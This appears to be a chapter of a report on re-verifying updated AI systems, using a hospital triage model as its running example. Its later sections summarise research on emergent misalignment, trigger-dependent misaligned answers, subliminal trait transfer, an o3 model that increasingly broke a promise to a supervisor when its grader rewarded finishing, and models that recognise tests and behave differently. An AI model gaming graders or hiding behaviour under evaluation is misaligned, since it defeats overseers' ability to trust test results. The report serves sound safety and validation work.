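Here α is the total error rate, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p of the earlier rounds could have ended in approval. With α = 0.05, the first test's share of the error rate is 0.0125, and the tenth test's share, after two approvals, is about 0.000001.

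As the allowed error rate shrinks, only larger improvements can pass. Suppose two versions of the triage model disagree about 10% of true cases. By the paper's formula, a new version tested on 400 true cases would have to be about 5 points better to pass the first test reliably, and 8.5 points better to pass the tenth. With 10,000 true cases, 1.7 points would be enough to pass the tenth test. Reuse therefore suits products with very large test sets, and a single hospital would gain little from it.

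Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the team ran each approval method 30 times. With a test set of 2,000 cases, the simple rule of keeping the best scorer led to about 390 promotions across the 30 runs, of which 75 were false, meaning they brought no real improvement. REUSE made only about three promotions per run instead of 13, and none were false. The final programs were almost equally good, gaining 7.02 points with REUSE and 7.04 with the simple rule. The false promotions did little lasting harm here because later improvements made up for them. They matter more in a hospital, where each version is used on patients before the next one replaces it.

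For AI agents, running the tests can be expensive. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, reduce the cost by running all the candidates through the tasks in the same random order and stopping as soon as the result is clear. They also use scores from earlier rounds to help predict the remaining scores. In six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, the method needed only 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions. But it guarantees only which version does better on that set of tasks, so it doesn't protect against a version that fits those tasks too closely. It also wouldn't save the triage hospital much, because the hospital's model costs almost nothing to run and the shortage is of patients with known outcomes.

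An error budget can also be combined with limits on what may change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent whose underlying model stays frozen. The agent can modify only a small adapter and the surrounding software, and each modification must pass a test that uses up part of a fixed budget.

### A lifetime guarantee for AI analysts

Developers can get unlimited fresh test data if they can simulate it. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun and colleagues use simulation to test agents that run statistical analyses. One decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. The other decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. A false positive means declaring two different products equivalent, or launching a feature that doesn't work.

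The method, called continual validation, has four steps:

1. The validator, a person or program separate from the developer, freezes the proposed version.
2. The validator simulates new datasets in which the correct answer is "no", under a range of scenarios such as different sample sizes and drop-out rates.
3. The validator runs the new version on these datasets and calculates an upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate in each scenario.
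4. If every bound is within the limit, the new version goes into use. Otherwise, the current version stays.

Each confidence bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the method makes this chance smaller with every update. For update r, it is:

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

Here δ is the total risk allowed over the system's lifetime, and δ₀ is the part set aside for checking the standard analysis the validator uses for comparison. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the risks for all updates add up to at most δ − δ₀, however many updates there are. With δ = 0.005 and δ₀ = 0.001, the first update gets about 0.0024 and the tenth about 0.000024.

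Adding up these risks proves the main theorem. The probability of ever deploying a version whose false-positive rate exceeds the limit in a tested scenario is at most δ. The developer can choose updates in any way, including by studying earlier results, because the validator freezes each version before creating its test data. To meet a target of 0.05 for every decision, the limit must be (0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 0.0452.

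Later updates need more simulated data, but not dramatically more. If a version's true false-positive rate is half a percentage point below the limit, about 97,000 datasets per scenario are enough for the first update and about 230,000 for the hundredth, according to the paper's formula.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, false-positive rates reached 0.098 for the drug agent and 0.183 for the shopping agent. With continual validation, the rates were at most 0.045 and 0.044. The validated agents still had 82% and 96% of the power (the chance of detecting a real effect) that the best choice of valid updates would have given.

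A rule that accepted any update with a proven gain in power did much worse. It let the shopping agent's false-positive rate reach 0.817, because an agent can gain power by saying "yes" more often. Reusing one fixed set of simulated studies worked for the shopping agent. But in four of the 20 runs with the drug agent, this method approved a version with a false-positive rate above 0.05, because the harmful updates failed only in scenarios that the set didn't include.

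Most deployed systems can't use this method, because it needs simulated data for which the correct answer is known. A statistician can simulate a trial of two products that differ by a chosen amount, but nobody can invent a patient's readings and know whether that patient would have deteriorated. The hospital could train a simulator on past patients, but a new version might then pass by repeating the simulator's mistakes. Even the drug agent's rate exceeded 0.05 in up to 24 of 690 scenarios outside the validation set, although it never rose above 0.058.

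The hospital could apply the same shrinking error rates to tests on real patients, but it would soon run short of patients. Suppose the total risk is 5%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of showing that a version with a sensitivity of 0.90 is above the minimum of 0.85. The first update would need about 340 true cases. The tenth would need about 870, which would take ten months to collect.

### Certifying the training procedure

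If a developer retrains a model regularly, a regulator may want to know how often the training goes wrong. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) measure this in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* by repeating the training many times. They use "recipe" for everything that determines the result apart from chance, including the base model, the training data, the settings and the software. Chance comes from the random seed, a number that controls choices such as the order of the training examples.

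They trained nine language models to detect false answers to questions, each with four amounts of training data. They ran each of the resulting 36 recipes 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was below 0.70.

An average score can hide such failures. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several scoring close to chance. The average was 0.884, and hardly any run scored near that. Of the 27 recipes with an average above 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

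Choi and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If a recipe fails with probability q, the chance of no failures in 59 independent runs is (1 − q)⁵⁹. For q = 0.05, this is 0.0485, so a recipe with a failure rate above 5% would succeed in all 59 runs less than 5% of the time. Therefore, 59 runs without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%. Fifty-eight runs would be slightly too few, because 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051. A claim of at most 1% at 99% confidence takes 459 runs without a failure. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every one, because otherwise it could stop after a lucky streak or leave out failures.

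The result applies only to the data used to produce it. One model, BERT-base, failed in none of its 59 runs on the question-answering task, but in 20 of 29 runs when the team trained it in much the same way on dialogue data. A planned update also uses new data, so strictly speaking it comes from a new recipe. Six more months of patient data from the same hospital is a much smaller change than a new task, so the old result is still some evidence. But the developer can easily repeat the runs, which need no extra labelled cases. For the models in the study, 59 runs took between seven minutes and about 2.6 hours of computing.

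Each version still needs its own test even if the failure rate is low, because the latest training run may be one of the failures. If at most 5% of runs produce a harmful version, and the release test passes 3% of harmful versions, the chance of releasing one is at most 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15% per update. This limit covers only failures that are due to chance in training. If the patients have changed or the outcome records are wrong, all 59 runs may go wrong together.

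The same idea could help with online learning, where the FAA wants assurance of the learning process itself. A developer could run the learner on many random samples of past patients and count the runs in which its sensitivity ever fell below the minimum. This would show how reliably the learner handles conditions like those in the records, but it couldn't test for kinds of drift the hospital has never seen.

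### A testing schedule for the triage model

The triage model's change plan allows one update every six months, or ten in five years. With a pass mark of 354 out of 400, about 3% of versions with a true sensitivity of only 0.85 would pass. If all ten candidates had that sensitivity, the chance that at least one would pass would be 26%.

The hospital could lower this to less than 10% by raising the pass mark to 357, but a version as good as the certified one would then fail 28% of the time instead of 14%. If the current model loses a point of sensitivity each quarter, wrongly rejecting a good update means about ten more missed patients over the next six months. Wrongly approving a version with a sensitivity of 0.85 means about 16 more, but the higher mark prevents this for only about 2% of harmful candidates. On these figures, the higher mark would reduce missed patients only if more than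 four in five candidates were harmful. The hospital would do better to keep the mark at 354 and make sure harmful candidates are rare.

The developer can train 59 versions and name one as the candidate before the assessor opens the sealed test set, so that nobody can pick the version with the luckiest score. The assessor then runs all 59 on the same cases. If any version flags fewer than 340 of the 400 true cases, a measured sensitivity below 0.85, the developer has to investigate the training procedure before releasing anything. If the training involves no randomness, as in some simple regression models, the developer can vary it by drawing a different random sample of the training data for each run.

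The hospital also needs an occasional check for slow decline, because the plan's comparisons with earlier versions can miss small losses. If the current and original versions disagree about a share d of true cases, the number needed to show that the current version is no more than ε worse is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / ε²

This gives an 80% chance of success if the versions are equally good. With d = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, n is about 1,540 true cases, which one hospital would need 18 months to collect. Five similar hospitals running the same versions could collect them in 16 weeks. A single hospital could use the 520 true cases from a version's six months in service, enough for a margin of 3.4 points. If the original still has a sensitivity of 0.90, that margin would keep the current version above 0.86.

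| Test | When | New true cases | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Before each release | None, because it uses the release test's cases | All 59 versions flag at least 340 of 400 |
| Release test | Every six months | 400 | All the criteria in the change plan, including at least 354 of 400 flagged |
| Comparison with the original, one hospital | Every two years | None, because it uses 520 cases from normal service | At most 3.4 points worse |
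| Comparison with the original, five hospitals | Every two years | 1,540 in total | At most 2 points worse |

The release tests use 800 of the hospital's 1,040 true cases each year. Each test includes 400 true cases and about 20,000 patients who did not deteriorate, whose outcomes the hospital needs to measure specificity. The hospital can take all these outcomes from its records. If a doctor had to spend five minutes confirming each one, a single test would take about 1,700 hours.

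Monthly updates would require cases from about five hospitals, and 60 release tests over five years instead of ten tests. At the same pass mark, the worst-case chance of approving at least one harmful version would rise from 26% to 84%, so the hospitals would need a stricter mark and even more cases per test.

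## Finding out what a deployed system has learned

The release test shows how many true cases a new version of the triage model catches, but not what the version has learned to look for. If the model is a logistic regression, the developer can read this from the parameters, because each one weights a single input. A deep network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of parameters, hardly any of which means anything on its own. A re-verifier (whoever repeats the tests after a change) therefore has to infer it from the outputs, the training data and whatever measurements are possible inside the network. The outputs are incomplete evidence, because any set of test cases covers only some of the situations the system will meet.

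### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same score on a test and still behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on test data resembling the training data. The procedure does not favour any of these models over the others, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

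One of their examples is a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two versions with almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore have received a better or worse model depending on the random starting values.

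The team also trained 50 copies of an image classifier. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Any two copies gave different answers for about 16% of ordinary images, although they got nearly the same number right. In another experiment, 100 versions of a language model all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging how similar two sentences are. But they differed widely in how closely their associations between professions and gender matched real employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

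Faulty training data cause a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink would help any model trained on those photographs predict cancer, so the developer needs better photographs. With underspecification, the data may be good enough to produce a sound model, but training won't reliably produce one. A new training run on the same data can therefore introduce a fault that the previous version didn't have.

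Choi and colleagues, some of whose repeated training runs failed even on the ordinary test, provide newer evidence that training settings matter as well as random seeds. When they trained the language model Mistral-7B for longer, at a lower learning rate and with a few other changes, the share of failed runs fell from 21% to 2%. They also point out that a failed version can appear to work. If a detector of false answers has learned nothing and never flags anything, its users see the same thing as when every answer is true.

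### New errors behind a better average

Suppose an old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A new version corrects 40 of the old errors and makes 30 new ones, raising accuracy from 90% to 91%. But users had learned to trust the system on the 30 cases it now gets wrong. Accuracy would rise by the same amount with 10 corrections and no new errors, or with 100 corrections and 90 new errors. The change in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how many new errors an update introduced.

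Researchers call the new errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = 30 / 900 = 3.3%

This rate is also an average, and the new errors may fall mostly on one group, like the dialysis patients in the poisoning example. The developer should therefore break the rate down by group.

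In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured how such updates affect people. They hired online workers to sort 150 objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer calculated, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

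The payments show how a more accurate version can do harm. A worker who knows the original pattern accepts 80 answers in every 100, all of them right, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all of the new version's errors fall on other objects. If the worker carries on as before, 65 of the 80 accepted answers are right and 15 are wrong:

(65 × 4 − 15 × 16) / 100 = 0.2 cents per object

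In the study, workers did worse after an update that introduced new errors than they would have if Marvin had stayed the same, because they had to learn a new pattern. An update that only removed errors helped workers.

Workers in the game could rely only on their experience of Marvin, whereas a doctor can sometimes see that a patient is seriously ill even when the model hasn't flagged them. This would make the harm smaller in a hospital. But the workers learned after every object whether they had been right, while the triage model's users wait 30 days to find out, so they would take far longer to adjust.

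Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent negative flips. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was much better at ranking patients by risk, but it was right in only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Few real updates involve such a large jump in data. The team then added an extra training penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Developers could avoid many new errors this way with little loss of accuracy, though avoiding nearly all of them lowered accuracy more.

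*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, for example if the triage model began sorting patients into three risk levels instead of two. *No Universal Signal* examines whether signals available while a language model runs can predict which of its correct answers will become wrong after an update. As its title indicates, no signal does so universally. The developer therefore has to run both versions on the same cases and count the negative flips.

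The count needs a baseline, because copies that differ only in their random seed also disagree. The 59 training runs in the triage model's testing schedule can provide one. If two of those runs typically disagree about 2% of patients, an update that changes the flags of 2.5% has changed little more than a new seed would, but one that changes 8% needs an explanation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

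Fine-tuning a language model can also change its behaviour on subjects the training data never mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks, in which each answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw.

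The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

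Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the answers seem to show matters, as well as their content. If so, an inspector who checked only the answers could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Testers can easily miss the effect. Some models gave misaligned answers only when a question contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Others appeared normal until the team asked for answers in the form of code, which resembled the training data. Stopping the training early is not a simple remedy, because misalignment can begin to grow while the model is still improving at its task. This happened after about 40 steps in an open model from Alibaba that the team checked every ten steps.

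Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a trait can spread from one model to another through data unrelated to it. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

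The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. The rate was about 8% when the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the team kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

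The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters, or from closely matched models. A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let g be the gradient of the model's output for some unrelated input. The teacher's output for that input differs from the original model's by about g·Δ. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared gap moves by a positive multiple of (g·Δ)g. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

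Δ · (g·Δ)g = (g·Δ)² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change whatever the input was about, except in the rare case where the overlap is exactly zero, when it moves neither towards it nor away from it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. They also show the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models.

Successive versions of a system can easily meet the condition of a shared starting point, since they may come from the same base model. Developers also often train a new version on the outputs of an earlier one. The triage model is less exposed because it learns from hospital records. But if the developer used the old version's risk scores to fill in missing outcomes, the new version could also inherit other traits from the old one.

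A longer training run can also change what a model responds to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Ordinary tests can't tell the two apart, which makes this a modern case of underspecification.

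To separate them, the team fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it could complete its task with that tool.

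| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The team found a similar increase on a task about falsifying reports. They also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

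The subject and size of the training data for a small update are poor guides to what needs testing. The developer of a language model should test behaviour unrelated to that data after every round of fine-tuning, even if the parameters changed only slightly. Test results from early in training are also weak evidence about the model's behaviour later in training.

But these experiments don't show that ordinary retraining usually has such effects. Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful answers, and the models they trained on secure code stayed normal. Most follow-up studies also used at least partly synthetic data. One did find broad misalignment after training on incorrect answers written by people, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherent answers. Cloud and colleagues gave their teacher models the traits on purpose, and say it remains unclear which traits can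 spread. The o3 result comes from a single run. Cursor's Tab model learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, which is a form of grading, so its maker has reason to run a similar check, although the o3 result isn't evidence that Tab has the problem.

### Comparing what two versions do

Methods for finding out what a version has learned require different levels of access. To use a regression suite, a developer only needs to be able to run the system. The suite can be very informative if the developer repeats each case many times, as Xu and Wu did.

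A test suite can find only the problems its designers thought of, and it easily misses rare ones. If a new error affects one true case in 1,000, a random sample of 400 true cases will contain no example of it about two times out of three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). A hospital with about 1,000 true cases a year would see about one affected patient in that time, but a manufacturer supplying 100 similar hospitals would have about 100.

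D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests, which examine behaviour that an average score doesn't measure. For the triage model, the developer could report results separately for each age group, or run the model on readings from a new brand of laboratory equipment. The developer could also change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the format of a date, and check that the predicted risk stays the same.

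A re-verifier with access to both the old and new versions can compare their outputs on chosen inputs without knowing the right answers. The triage model's cumulative-change trigger already does this with 2,000 stored patients. With language models, the differences are harder to describe because two answers can differ in countless ways. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of describing them automatically. A method in which a language model describes the differences in words did about as well as one that analyses features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler parts. The language model method also tended to find more general differences, which are probably more useful to someone deciding on a release. But it can't find a change that doesn't show up on any of the chosen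 inputs, such as a response to a secret trigger.

A re-verifier can instead search for the inputs on which the versions differ most. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether this helps people judge an update. Their analysis covered 280 participants, who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants saw the old agent and an updated one side by side and chose between them. One group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, and another saw them on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

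When an update had made the agent worse overall, the group that saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the familiar board. The second group accepted most of the harmful updates, yet it gave its demonstrations higher ratings for showing how the feedback had changed the agent. A developer who demonstrates an update on the cases that prompted it may therefore persuade users even when the update is bad.

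The participants were not experts, and the grid was much simpler than a hospital. But the hospital could easily copy the method. It would run both versions on the past year's 53,000 patients, sort them by how much their predicted risk changed, and ask a doctor to review the 50 largest changes. These 50 can't show how common errors are, because the hospital chose them for being extreme. This review would also miss a small change that affects many people, such as a slight fall in predicted risk for everybody just above the cut-off, so the hospital would still need the count of flips.

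### Examining the training data and the model's internals

Access to the training data lets a re-verifier catch some faults before they affect anyone. A reader who knows about security would notice that every answer in Betley and colleagues' dataset contained a flaw. But Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect a trait in their filtered data by reading the most common number sequences themselves, having an AI judge classify the data, or putting examples in a model's context window to see whether it would pick up the trait.

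The amount of data a filter rejects can be more informative than the data it keeps. In the mathematics experiment, the filter removed wrong answers and anything an AI judge found suspicious. It rejected 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, but only 12% and 23% of those from two aligned teachers. A developer who looked only at the remaining solutions would have seen nothing wrong. A high rejection rate can have an innocent cause, such as a teacher that is bad at arithmetic, but the developer should find the cause before using the remaining data. Cloud and colleagues also want safety evaluations to track where models and data came from. This seems the most practical defence, because the developer can record which model wrote a file even if nobody can detect the trait in it.

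The deepest access is to the activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Model diffing compares these numbers, or features that researchers extract from them, in two versions. One tool is the crosscoder, which describes both versions with a shared list of features:

activations of version A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

activations of version B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Each f measures how strongly a feature is present for a given input, and a and b are the patterns that represent the feature in versions A and B. If a₂ is almost zero and b₂ is not, feature 2 is probably new in version B. The investigator then looks at the inputs with the largest f₂ and tries to work out what the feature represents.

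The main advantage of model diffing is that nobody has to know beforehand what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that researchers have used it to study emergent misalignment and models with hidden triggers. The paper extends crosscoders to pairs of models with different architectures, which would help a company whose vendor replaces one model with another.

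Model diffing is not yet reliable enough to approve a version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that the extracted features may not match what the network really represents, and that it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a given feature. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) objects that crosscoders assume separate linear features can explain the whole difference between the base and fine-tuned models. It instead tries to rebuild that difference from interpretable parts and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's performance this recovers. A low figure shows a re-verifier that the explanation is incomplete. Since Kempf and colleagues got similar results from outputs alone, most re-verifiers should start with outputs and use internal methods when they have reason to distrust the outputs.

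### Systems that recognise a test

Outputs are hardest to trust when a system behaves differently in tests. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 test conversations, a tester would see about two failures instead of 20.

A system can do well in tests for the wrong reasons without intending to deceive anyone. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than the signs of disease. Such a model can do well on test images from familiar hospitals and badly elsewhere. Language models can also reason about being tested. When the team described a grader's preference directly in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted, so the team changed the models'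 beliefs by fine-tuning instead.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but a model can take account of a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

A re-verifier can make tests harder for the system to recognise by building them from real requests, with the same instructions, tools and stored notes that the system has in service. The results should also match those from a sample of ordinary use checked afterwards. If failures are much more common in service, the test was probably unrepresentative, whether or not the system recognised it. The method from the o3 study goes further, but it requires permission to fine-tune the model, which could have side effects.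 The team also warns that more capable models might notice that somebody had altered their beliefs. A developer shouldn't simply train a model to stop mentioning tests, because this could remove the evidence that it recognises them without changing how it behaves.

### The record for each version

Developers publish little of the information a re-verifier needs. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned language models, comprising the 100 most downloaded and 200 others drawn at random. Only three of the 300 descriptions included results from more than one training run, and none included how often training failed. Of the 200 drawn at random, 56% listed the random seed, usually the software's default of 42. Choi and colleagues propose a short document that would also state the required performance, the acceptable failure rate, and who chose and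 accepted these figures.

A re-verifier should ask for more than this, because a training procedure that seldom fails can still produce a version with new errors. The record for each version could have these entries:

| Entry | What the developer supplies | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version, the version it came from, and the full list of certified components | Changes that nobody reported |
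| Training data | Sources, dates, the share that each filter rejected, and any model that wrote or labelled examples | Faulty records and inherited traits |
| Training runs | Settings, pass mark, number of runs and failures, and how the developer chose the candidate | A lucky run from an unreliable procedure |
| Flips | Cases corrected and cases newly wrong, by group, against the current and original versions and the baseline for retraining alone | New errors behind a better average |
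| Stress tests | Results on subgroups, unfamiliar data and inputs with one changed detail | Differences between models with equal scores |
| Largest differences | The 50 patients whose predicted risk changed most, with a doctor's comments | Changes that nobody thought to test for |
| Unrelated behaviour | For language models, answers to questions outside the task, in several formats | Broad effects of narrow training |
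| Test conditions | How the tests differed from normal use, and any sign that the system recognised them | Results that may not apply in service |
| Unexplained changes | Each one still open, and the person who accepted it | Risks that nobody has taken responsibility for |

An online learner changes too often for its developer to record every version. The developer can instead save a copy each night, fill in the automatic entries (identity, training data and changed flags), and complete the other entries whenever a trigger requires a re-test.

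A company that builds on another firm's model may be unable to find out what data the vendor used or how many training runs it made. The company should write "unknown" in those entries instead of leaving them out. The re-verifier can then ask for more stress tests and a larger comparison of outputs, or limit the system to uses where a hidden fault would do little harm.

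## Monitoring an adapting system and rolling it back

A version can pass its release test and have a complete record, yet still fail in service. Developers therefore usually release each version in stages, so that a fault nobody tested for affects only a few people at first.

### Releasing a version in stages

The triage hospital would first run the new version silently. Both versions receive every patient's readings, but staff see only the old version's flags. A wrong unit or a missing input shows up within hours. After a week, the hospital can see whether the new version raises about 168 flags a week, as the certified one does, or 300. The first outcomes are available after 30 days. Silent running puts no patient at risk, but it can't show how staff would respond to the new version's flags, because they don't see them.

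Next, the hospital uses the new version for a random 10% of patients (an A/B test, in software companies' terms). Staff now act on its flags, so the hospital can find out whether they trust, ignore or misread them. But this group includes only two true cases a week, so after 13 weeks the measured sensitivity would have a standard error of about 6 points. The hospital would notice a version that missed half its cases, but probably not one whose sensitivity had dropped by 5 points. This stage is mainly useful for limiting the harm a bad version can do.

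Wider release exposes rare faults and problems of scale. If a new version sends more patients to intensive care, the beds may run out, and a trial on 10% of patients wouldn't reveal that. Once the hospital uses the new version for every patient, it has no comparison group, so it should keep the old version running silently, without acting on its output.

Monitoring then continues for as long as the version is in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for this. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between the developer, who tracks drift and stability, and the organisation using the product, which checks that it is safe in daily practice. Their contract should require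 each to report problems to the other, because the developer can't see when nurses at one hospital begin to ignore the flags, and the hospital doesn't know whether other sites have the same problem.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Technical faults, changed flags, accuracy after the label delay | How staff respond |
| Small share | Misunderstood or ignored flags, large faults | Small losses, rare faults, effects of scale |
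| Wider release | Rare faults, pressure on beds and staff | Slow decline |
| Continued monitoring | Drift and slow decline | Anything nobody measures |

### Checking results at any time

A hospital wants to check the results as they come in, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the hospital runs it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. If the hospital repeats the test on its accumulated results after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and that chance approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

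Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solved this problem for deployed models with confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen sample size. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, but the hospital can look as often as it likes. It raises an alarm when:

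lower limit on the error rate in service > upper limit on the error rate at certification + tolerated increase

If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 5%.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting that the triage model has got worse. The gambler starts with £1. Each true case the model misses increases the gambler's money by half, and each one it catches reduces the money by one eighteenth. If sensitivity is still 0.90, the game is fair:

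0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 17/18 = 1

In a fair game, the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts, so the hospital can check the total every morning and raise an alarm at £20. The alarm takes about 250 true cases on average if sensitivity has fallen to 0.85, and about 90 if it has fallen to 0.80. Playing the same game against every possible sensitivity gives the confidence sequence, which consists of the values against which the gambler has not yet reached £20.

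This alarm is slow to detect a decline that follows a long good record. After a year at 0.90, the gambler typically has less than a hundredth of a penny and must win back the losses before a later decline can set off the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since release when the data keep changing, and this average also responds slowly. If the share of missed cases doubled from 10% to 20% after one year, the average would take another year to reach 15%.

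Their remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of the tests detects a change. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ intervals. A hospital that starts a test every week and wants that average to be at least five years would set δ at 1/260.

### Monitoring with few or no right answers

Later work has extended the method to models that change in service. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a form of online learning in which the model adjusts its parameters to incoming data without ever seeing the right answers. Their monitor uses the model's own uncertainty instead. In simplified form:

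average error in service ≥ share of uncertain cases in service − share of cases at certification that were uncertain but right

If the model was uncertain but right on 12% of cases at certification and is uncertain about 30% now, it must be getting at least 18% of cases wrong. Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the team resets the cut-off for "uncertain" after each adaptation, using 1,000 labelled examples from before release.

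The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on badly corrupted images. It raised none on satellite photographs whose drift remained within the tolerated limit. When the team set one model's learning rate far too high, the model soon put every image in the same class. The monitor detected this shortly afterwards, although it relied on the failing model's own outputs.

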